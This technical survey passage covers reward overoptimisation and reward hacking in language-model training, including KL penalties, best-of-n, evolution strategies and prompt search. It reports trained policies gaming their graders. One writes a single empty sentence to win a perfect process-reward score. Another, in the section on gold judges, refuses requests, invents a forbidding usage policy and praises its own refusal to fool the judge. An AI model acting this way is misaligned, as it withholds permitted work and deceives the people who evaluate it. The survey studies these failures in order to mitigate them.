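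### Errors in the penalty's gradient

Some KL penalties may not have worked as intended. Changing the policy's weights changes both the log ratio that KL divergence averages and how often each response is sampled. Code that only differentiates an estimate from sampled responses misses the change in frequency. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point to this pattern in open-source projects and in GRPO's published pseudocode.

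For the policy that gives a long answer with probability p, starting from 0.5, the table shows how fast KL divergence rises with p. This rate determines how strongly the penalty should pull p back toward 0.5.

| p | Correct gradient | From differentiating the log ratio | From differentiating the lower-variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0 | 4.44 |

The gradient of the log ratio averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. The lower-variance estimate adds π₀/π − 1 to the log ratio. Its gradient is, on average, that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. This gradient is nearly correct close to the initial policy but twice as strong as it should be at p = 0.9.

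Tang and Munos found the same pattern in language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, the lower-variance version and the correct one gave similar results, because the policy stayed close to its starting point. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The two models started far apart, and the lower-variance version made little progress.

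These errors probably do not explain the result of Gao and colleagues, because a penalty with an average gradient of zero could not have made their runs level off earlier. In Tang and Munos's experiments, runs with a stronger penalty reached the same training reward at a lower KL divergence, much as Gao and colleagues found for the proxy score. But Tang and Munos did not measure a separate true score, so their results do not show that a correctly implemented penalty raises it.

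### Penalties that did better

Ackermann and colleagues found that a modified KL penalty helped. They periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved from the last replacement rather than from the start. On a summarisation task, this gave better results and led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

Ackermann and colleagues base their explanation on the shape of the proxy score. If the true score changes only gradually between similar responses, and two nearly identical responses receive very different proxy scores, at least one of those proxy scores must be wrong. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy produces many such pairs, while one at a flat peak produces few. They therefore propose gradient regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the policy gradient and steers training towards flatter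 peaks.

In one test they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school mathematics, with a larger model that had access to the correct answers acting as judge. Without the regulariser, the gradient grew as the true score collapsed. Adding the regulariser prevented the collapse, and it also performed better than a KL penalty across their other experiments. Their theory assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out flat peaks where the proxy is wrong.

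Another approach is to reweight responses by how reliable the sign of each one's advantage is. An error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way, while an error in the size changes how fast the response becomes more or less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes this method and reports that the true reward kept improving where ordinary training degraded it. Both this method and gradient regularisation use information about the reward model's likely errors, which distance from the initial policy does not provide.

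### Why the true score turns

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the decline geometrically for environments with a finite number of states and actions, such as a small grid that an agent walks across. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, so a reward function can be represented as a direction in the same space. The points that policies can reach form a convex solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random.

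Suppose the proxy and true rewards point in directions 60° apart. Training starts inside the solid and follows the proxy's direction, so each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy score and cos 60° = 0.5 to the true score. When the path reaches a face, it has to slide along that face. If this turns the path by 45°, the proxy score still rises by cos 45° = 0.71 per unit. The true score changes by cos 105° = −0.26 per unit if the path turns away from the true direction, and by cos 15° = 0.97 if it turns towards it.

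The true score falls whenever the path is more than 90° from the true direction. If the proxy's direction is 60° from the true direction, this can happen once the path turns just over 30° away from the proxy's direction, whereas a proxy 20° from the true direction allows a turn of up to 70° before the score can fall. Under steepest ascent, the path's angle to the proxy's direction increases as training continues, so a fall becomes more likely.

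In this account, the proxy is no less accurate at the end of training than at the start. The true score starts to fall because the policy can no longer improve both rewards at once. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves. Both could happen in a language model.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the decline is in grid, tree-shaped and randomly generated environments, using proxies at varying angles to the true reward. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They applied optimisation pressure by weakening a term that rewards randomness in the policy. They computed the policies with a planning algorithm instead of training on rollouts, so the falls did not depend on noisy sampling or a learned reward model.

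The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose a developer knows only that the true score's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. The true score cannot fall while the path stays within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction. The path stays within that angle as long as the proxy gain per unit of distance stays above sin θ times its maximum rate. For θ = 60°, the developer should stop when the rate falls below 87% of the maximum, and for θ = 20°, below 34%.

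The stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but on average it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the developer sets θ too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

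For a language model, estimating both the frequencies and θ would be difficult. Some evidence also suggests that a slowing proxy score may not give a usable warning. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising almost linearly with d while the gold score fell. The comparison is loose because d is not the distance that Karwowski and colleagues use.

### Abrupt transitions in earlier work

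A smooth fitted curve can also miss a sudden change in behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In five cases, more capable agents earned lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. The researchers increased capability mainly by enlarging the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

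In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller policies learned to merge a car onto a highway while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp. This let the many cars on the highway move faster, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car never arrived, so the average commute became longer. This change was hard to predict from the performance of the smaller policies.

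Pan and colleagues also varied the number of training steps in the Atari game. At first the proxy and true rewards rose together, then the true reward fell. Their results on policy size differ from those of Gao and colleagues, whose two policies overoptimised to a similar degree. But those two policies differed in size by only a factor of five, so a sharp threshold could easily lie outside that range.

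### Curves for direct alignment methods

Direct alignment methods train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or new rollouts. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. These methods might seem less exposed to overoptimisation because no reward model scores the policy's new responses.

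Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms degrade in a similar way to reinforcement learning. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven settings of the constraint on KL divergence. The true score was the win rate, which measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak constraints, most models peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model reached the highest KL divergence and began to degrade almost immediately. IPO degraded less than the other methods.

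Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that the logarithmic formula captures something specific to gradient-based training.

### Training against process reward models

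Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which should make it harder to earn a high score with bad reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, against two process reward models. They ran GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and used final-answer accuracy as the true score.

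| Process reward model | How it scores a solution | Proxy score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Score of the last step | About 0.1, rising above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Lowest score of any step | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

When trained against the Qwen model, the policy learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so its lowest step score was perfect.

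When trained against the Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of the score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The initial policy had scored 0.246, so by this measure 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but it did not reflect correct solutions either, because accuracy stayed close to zero.

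In the same kind of test before training, rephrasing changed most scores by less than 0.1, which suggested that wording hardly mattered. The weakness became visible only after optimisation had produced text that exploited it, so testing a reward model on ordinary solutions would have missed it.

Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to search for strings of tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 tokens, they raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954. The search did not raise the Qwen model's score at all, although reinforcement learning exploited that model within 100 steps. Resistance to the gradient search therefore did not predict resistance to reinforcement learning. On the smaller Skywork model, the successful strings also lay in broad regions of high scores, which is evidence against the idea that exploitable errors always form sharp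 peaks.

In these runs, proxy scores rose without a matching gain in accuracy. The runs provide little evidence about the shape of a degradation curve, because the problems were so hard for such a small model that its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

### When the gold judge fails too

Liu and colleagues trained policies that overoptimised in two different ways. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning followed the familiar pattern, in which proxy scores rise and gold scores eventually fall. Policies also overoptimised when the judges reasoned before scoring, but they achieved very high gold scores and so appeared successful.

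The responses themselves were poor. In one case, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge rated such responses highly, even though Liu and colleagues had already added instructions to its prompt to guard against manipulation. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

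In this case overoptimisation occurred even though the gap between the proxy and gold scores was small, because the proxy and gold judges shared the weakness that the policy exploited. The judges' accuracy on existing responses also gave little warning, because after training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge.

### Constraining the direction of updates

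KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether it moved towards better answers or towards a loophole. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to control the direction instead. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems, with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They measured the true score on problems without the loophole.

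In training without reward hacking, the main directions of the weight changes at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In runs that exploited the loophole, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers fell below 0.1.

Their method starts with brief supervised training on clean data and identifies the directions that account for most of the resulting weight change. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. The comparison included gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), another method that favours flat solutions.

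| Method | Peak true score | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Without the constraint, the proxy score reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, and the true score later fell to zero. All the runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001, so the experiment does not show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the collapse. Gradient regularisation only delayed the collapse, whereas Ackermann and colleagues reported a stronger result in their own experiments.

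The directional constraint worked much better, but it needs clean training data. Deng and colleagues describe their study, which covers one model and one loophole, as preliminary. The policy avoided the loophole for all 400 steps tested with one trusted direction, and for about 200 steps with five or ten. A tighter constraint gave longer protection but a slightly lower peak.

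## Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and evolution strategies on the same reward

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against KL divergence for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, and also far more before the gold score starts to fall.

The two fitted formulas, here with invented coefficients, show how large the difference can be. If best-of-n has a = 1 and b = 0.25, its true score is d(1 − 0.25d). If reinforcement learning has a = 0.6 and b = 0.24, its true score is d(0.6 − 0.24 log d).

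| KL (nats) | Candidates that best-of-n needs | True score, best-of-n | True score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | −0.53 | 1.08 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats, as in the earlier example. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 20 nats and would not return to zero until about 148. A developer who stopped a reinforcement learning run at 4 nats because best-of-n peaks there would give up a fifth of the available gain.

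The proxy score can also serve as a measure of optimisation, since both methods raise it directly. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, though they did not coincide. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. A developer who used best-of-n results to predict gold scores from proxy scores would therefore overestimate reinforcement learning's gold score at the start and underestimate it at its peak.

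Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation within one method, but that researchers should not use it to compare methods. A change unrelated to the reward increases the divergence without raising either score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. They ran PPO mostly on default settings, so the gap between the two curves could differ under other settings.

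### Where the extra KL divergence goes

For a given prompt, the KL divergence is the sum of two parts. The first measures how much the distribution of proxy scores has shifted, and the second measures how much the policy has changed the relative probabilities of responses with the same proxy score.

Best-of-n changes only the distribution of scores. It selects by score alone, so two responses with equal scores keep their relative frequencies, provided that it breaks ties at random. Training also changes wording that doesn't affect the reward model's score. Suppose the initial policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the reward model scores both equally. If training happens to raise "Sure" to 90%, this adds 0.368 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy. Ten such independent changes add 3.7 nats, about the same KL divergence as best-of-n with 107 candidates,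 without changing the proxy score or the true score.

In the earlier stock-phrase example, training changed only the frequency of the phrase, so it added no unnecessary divergence. Real training runs also make changes that add divergence without increasing the reward.

Best-of-n uses KL divergence almost as efficiently as possible. Gui and colleagues showed in 2024 that it achieves the optimal win rate against the initial policy for a given KL divergence, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) summarise the result in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. With continuous scores, the best of ten samples beats a fresh sample 90.91% of the time, and no policy at the same 1.40 nats can exceed 90.95%. For the best of two samples, the win rate is 66.7% and the limit at the same KL divergence is 67.6%.

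Those wins are measured by the score used for selection, which in practice is the proxy. A method that raises the proxy score efficiently is also efficient at finding outputs that the proxy overrates. This fits the curves of Gao and colleagues, where the true score rises and then falls within fewer nats of KL divergence under best-of-n than under reinforcement learning.

A weight update for one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts, which selection does not do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares a policy that shares its weights across prompts with policies trained separately for each prompt. Sharing weights reduced reward hacking in some conditions and increased it in others. In one series of runs, the shared policy's rate of hacked answers rose from 5.1% to 100% as the conditions changed, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 0%. The separate policies hacked less than the base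 model throughout.

A KL penalty did not reliably help the shared policy either. In a condition where sharing had suppressed hacking, a strong penalty removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Moving away from the initial policy had been an improvement in that condition.

### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n generates n samples for every answer. Distillation moves this computation into training, which adjusts the weights until a single sample resembles the best of n. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) briefly surveys several training objectives for doing this. Sessa and colleagues minimise a divergence that combines both directions of KL. Amini and colleagues estimate the reward distribution of best-of-n winners and update the policy to match it. Gui and colleagues, and Pace and colleagues, train on the best and worst responses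 in each batch.

Some of these methods use a fixed set of winners, while others sample again from the distilled policy and repeat, which multiplies the optimisation pressure. If distillation is exact and scores have no ties, taking the best of n samples from a policy that already reproduces best-of-n is equivalent to best-of-n². Three rounds of best-of-10 therefore match best-of-1,000 with 30 samples per prompt instead of 1,000, and six rounds match best-of-1,000,000, a KL divergence of 12.8 nats from the initial policy. Because the weights carry the gains from one round to the next, repeated distillation can reach a degree of overoptimisation that few developers would have the compute to reach by sampling alone.

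An exact copy of best-of-n would have the same true score as best-of-n. A real distilled policy only approximates it, and training that policy, like reinforcement learning, can increase KL divergence through irrelevant changes in wording and cause behaviour learned on one prompt to appear on others. Its true score could therefore fall anywhere between the best-of-n and reinforcement learning curves.

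Reward models can also carry best-of-n into the weights. Developers often build comparison data by sampling N responses, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with a response that lost. Pukdee and colleagues work out what a reward model learns from such data. If the rejected response is an independent sample from the initial policy, the ideal reward is, up to a constant,

log(probability under best-of-N / probability under the initial policy).

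Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(reward/λ). With λ = 1, the result is exactly the best-of-N distribution. With λ = 0.5, the factor is squared and the result is the best-of-(2N − 1) distribution. Comparisons built from ten candidates therefore produce a policy equivalent to the best of 19 at λ = 0.5 and the best of 91 at λ = 0.1.

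In this idealised case, selection and reinforcement learning arrive at the same policy. The inefficiency that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come at least partly from the path that actual training takes, since it is not inherent in optimising a reward through the weights. The equivalence is only approximate for ordinary data sets, where the rejected response comes from the same N candidates as the winner, but Pukdee and colleagues prove that for bounded reward models the difference shrinks as N grows.

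### Best-of-n after reinforcement learning

Developers can also train a policy first and then sample several answers from it, but training tends to make the answers more alike. Bagirov and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model, on programming-contest problems, rewarding each program by the fraction of unit tests it passed. Training raised the chance that a single program was correct from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered the chance that at least one of 128 programs was correct from 54.1% to 51.6%. The trained policy almost never produced some correct solutions that the initial policy had occasionally found.

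Their remedy is to train for the highest reward among k samples, called max@k, instead of the average reward. Suppose k = 2 and four programs for one problem pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tests. The programs form six pairs, and each program belongs to three of them. To calculate a program's new reward, the method adds up the higher reward from each of its three pairs and divides the total by six.

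| Original reward | Higher reward in each of its three pairs | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The two weakest programs now receive the same reward, because a program that improves from 0 to 0.2 still loses to any better program it is paired with. Most of the remaining difference in reward is between the best program and the rest. This reduces the training pressure against unusual attempts that mostly fail.

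An exact calculation is impractical when the samples come from a slightly older version of the policy, as they usually do in GRPO. Bagirov and colleagues use an approximation that works when the older and current versions are close. Their method improved max@k by up to 3.7 percentage points over the alternatives.

They treat the unit tests as the goal and do not measure a separate true score. If the tests are flawed, the same objective would reward a policy for occasionally producing an incorrect program that passes them, because only one of the k programs has to pass. Such a rare exploit can raise the maximum reward a great deal while hardly changing the average.

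The KL divergence of such a hybrid from the initial policy is larger than the sum of the divergences from its two steps. Suppose the initial policy's proxy scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and ideal training with a KL penalty of λ = 0.5 raises their average by 2 points. The trained policy is then 2 nats from the initial policy. Taking the best of ten from the trained policy adds another 1.54 points and moves the result 1.4 nats from the trained policy. These divergences sum to 3.4 nats, but the hybrid is 6.5 nats from the initial policy because the selected responses are disproportionately those whose probability training had already raised the most. Mroueh's ceiling also rules out 3.4 nats, since a gain of 3.54 points requires at least 6.3.

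### Changing weights without backpropagation

Reinforcement learning differs from best-of-n in two respects at once. It changes the weights, and it finds the change by backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards through the network. Evolution strategies change the weights without backpropagation, so they can help to show which of these differences matters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each step works as follows:

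1. Draw N sets of random noise, with one number for every weight. Scale the noise by a small constant σ and add each set to a copy of the weights.
2. Let each of the N perturbed models answer the training prompts, and average its rewards.
3. Rescale the N averages so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Multiply each set of noise by the rescaled reward of its model, average the N results, and move the original weights by a learning rate α times that average.

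Qiu and colleagues used N = 30, although earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. The perturbed models always choose the most probable next token, so differences in reward come only from the noise in the weights.

The next table follows one step with four perturbed models. One of the two weights shown affects the reward and the other does not.

| Perturbed model | Reward | Rescaled reward | Noise on the useful weight | Noise on the irrelevant weight |
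|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Average of noise × rescaled reward | | | 0.72 | −0.31 |

With α = 0.0005, the useful weight rises by 0.00036 and the irrelevant one falls by 0.00016. The irrelevant weight moves only because four samples are too few for the noise to cancel. It is equally likely to rise or fall on the next update, whereas the useful weight tends to keep rising.

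On average, an evolution strategies update follows the gradient of the reward averaged over the distribution of perturbed models. The method therefore estimates the gradient of this smoothed reward without computing it directly.

### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a proxy that is easy to cheat. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly, with a reward that was lower the more the response differed in length from the shortest correct answer. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer might be "Red", but any other three characters would earn the same reward because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

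They ran each setting four times for 1,000 iterations and tested the results on held-out prompts, with 20 responses per prompt. The table gives averages and standard deviations of the rescaled reward across runs.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
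| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

With a KL penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached a comparable reward without any KL penalty and never produced such strings.

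Qiu and colleagues left the runs that produced nonsense out of the KL averages, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO runs that stayed coherent and omit the divergence at which the others failed. The table therefore can't show whether evolution strategies avoided nonsense by staying closer to the initial policy or by moving in a different direction. In addition, the published formula for the divergence applies to single tokens, so its values may not be comparable with the whole-response figures of Gao and colleagues.

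Eight clean runs are also limited evidence, because even if evolution strategies produced nonsense in 31% of runs, eight clean runs in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. The experiment covers only one model and one simple, programmed reward. A learned reward model has many kinds of errors, some much harder to notice than meaningless symbols.

### Does smoothing prevent reward hacking?

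Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. One is that evolution strategies optimise the average reward across a neighbourhood of models. Suppose sensible short answers earn the current model a reward of 0.90 and its perturbed copies an average of 0.89, while a nonsense strategy earns 1.00 at one exact setting of the weights but only 0.40 on average across the copies. Evolution strategies would favour the sensible answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning could settle on the nonsense.

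The other reason is that GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many chances to produce an exploit. If a harmful symbol has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each position, 18% of 200-token responses will contain it, and training can then reinforce it. A perturbed model that always picks the most probable token will produce the symbol only if the noise has made it the most probable.

The conciseness experiment does not separate these explanations, because evolution strategies differed from GRPO in both respects. Sampling tokens from the perturbed models would be a simple test. Qiu and colleagues present the smoothing account as a hypothesis that still lacks direct evidence.

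Smoothing, like gradient regularisation, would protect only against exploits that break easily when the weights change. A habit such as padding answers could survive small perturbations, and a reward model that favours length would then give all the perturbed models high scores.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) expect evolution strategies to overfit the observed rewards when σ is too small, because the search then covers only a narrow neighbourhood. Too large a σ can make training collapse. If they are right, resistance to hacking also depends on a setting that developers have to choose, like the strength of a KL penalty.

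The GRPO runs used for comparison may also have been unusually weak. Qiu and colleagues reported a large advantage for evolution strategies on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same implementation of evolution strategies with a different implementation of GRPO, and the advantage disappeared.

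| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On Llama, evolution strategies performed about equally in both studies, while GRPO did more than twice as well in the later one. Across four tasks and two models, Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the disagreement. In the abstract of its conference version, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* claims an advantage over "established RL implementations", which is narrower than its original claim about reinforcement learning methods in general.

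This replication did not repeat the conciseness experiment, so it does not contradict the finding about nonsense answers. But if the GRPO set-up learned unusually badly on Countdown, it may also have been unusually prone to hacking.

### Drift that has nothing to do with the reward

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in sequence, with 200 examples per task. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO did.

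The movement of irrelevant weights explains nearly all of that distance. In each step, an irrelevant weight takes a random move with an average square of α²/N. After T steps, D such weights have moved a total distance of about

α × √(D × T / N).

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 steps per task. With 4 billion weights, the formula gives distances very close to the measured ones.

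| After training on | Distance from the formula | Measured distance, evolution strategies | Measured distance, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| Reading comprehension | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The reward does not appear in the formula, so a run with random rewards would have moved the weights about as far. Distance in weight space is therefore useless for comparing optimisation pressure between these two methods.

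KL divergence gives a different result on the task being trained. After training on Countdown, Hoy and colleagues measured 0.21 nats for evolution strategies and 0.38 for GRPO. This agrees with the low divergence in the conciseness experiment. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also cites a study by Schweighofer and colleagues in which evolution strategies stayed closer to the base model's outputs than reinforcement learning did on the training task.

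The order reversed on other tasks. Training on mathematics shifted the chemistry answers by 0.62 nats under evolution strategies and by 0.01 nats under GRPO. On average, the off-task shift was 53% of the on-task shift for evolution strategies and 23% for GRPO, though the evolution strategies figure varied widely across three runs. KL divergence therefore depends on the prompts used to measure it, and measuring it only on the training task can miss most of a policy's side effects.

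Some of that drift did harm. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. Instruction-following improved by 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found a larger decline on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. After about 200 iterations, Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value, a decline that the Countdown reward did not show.

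Ba and colleagues dispute that large weight drift causes forgetting. In their runs, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet the models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. When they reset the smaller weight changes to zero, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until very few changes remained, so most of the drift had little effect on that task. They attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues observed to overfitting on a small training set.

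That explanation fits the available results. Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues both trained on only 200 examples per task and found losses. But the studies also differ in their models, settings and tests, and none varied the number of examples while holding the rest fixed. Ba and colleagues also did not find uniform improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B, evolution strategies lowered average single-answer accuracy slightly, from 60.1% to 59.6%.

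The results suggest that evolution strategies leave more variety for best-of-n to select from than GRPO does. For Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised average single-answer accuracy from 44.1% to 47.1%, and evolution strategies raised it to 45.9%. The chance of at least one correct answer among 32 fell from 78.6% to 77.0% under GRPO but rose to 80.4% under evolution strategies. A reliable checker could use that variety to select better final answers, but with an unreliable checker, more variety might also mean more wrong answers that score well.

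## Search over prompts and programs

Prompt search rewrites a model's instructions, and program search rewrites code. In recent systems, a language model writes new candidates, a scorer rates them, and the next round starts from the better ones. The search produces one text that applies to every later input, so an exploit in that text persists, much as reinforcement learning leaves an exploit in the weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats text as a third thing to optimise, besides weights and the choice among outputs. He uses a small worked example to show that the location of a scoring defect changes which behaviour each method favours.

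### EvoPrompt

Guo and colleagues introduced EvoPrompt in 2024. It keeps a population of prompts and breeds new ones from them, with a language model doing the breeding. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, set out the steps for a version that evolves plans of action instead of prompts:

1. Score every member of the starting population.
2. Draw two parents, with probability proportional to their scores.
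3. Ask a language model to combine the parents into one child (crossover).
4. Ask it to alter the child (mutation).
5. Score the child, add it to the population, and drop the lowest-scoring member.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose four prompts for sorting film reviews score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. On a single draw, their chances of becoming a parent are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the parents are "Decide whether this review is positive or negative" and "Read the whole review before answering", the child might be "Read the whole review, then decide whether it is positive or negative". Mutation might then change the question to whether the reviewer would recommend the film. If this child scores 0.7, it replaces the prompt that scored 0.2.

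The language model in this procedure never learns why a prompt scored well. The scores only determine which parents it sees.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, gives the language model much more to work with. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the training examples into a feedback set, for finding improvements, and a Pareto set, for comparing candidates. Each round runs as follows:

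1. Pick an existing prompt.
2. Run it on a small batch from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs, along with any text the scorer produced, such as compiler errors or the rubric items that an answer failed.
3. Show these records to a language model, which diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score has not improved.
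5. Otherwise, score it on the whole Pareto set and add it to the pool.

Some rounds merge two existing candidates instead. When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the Pareto set. This average also has finite-sample error.

The choice in step 1 gives the method its name. A search that always rewrites the prompt with the best average score can get stuck on variations of one idea. GEPA instead finds the prompts that have the top score on at least one example and removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every example. It then samples from the rest, with each prompt's probability proportional to the number of examples on which it has the top score.

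| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
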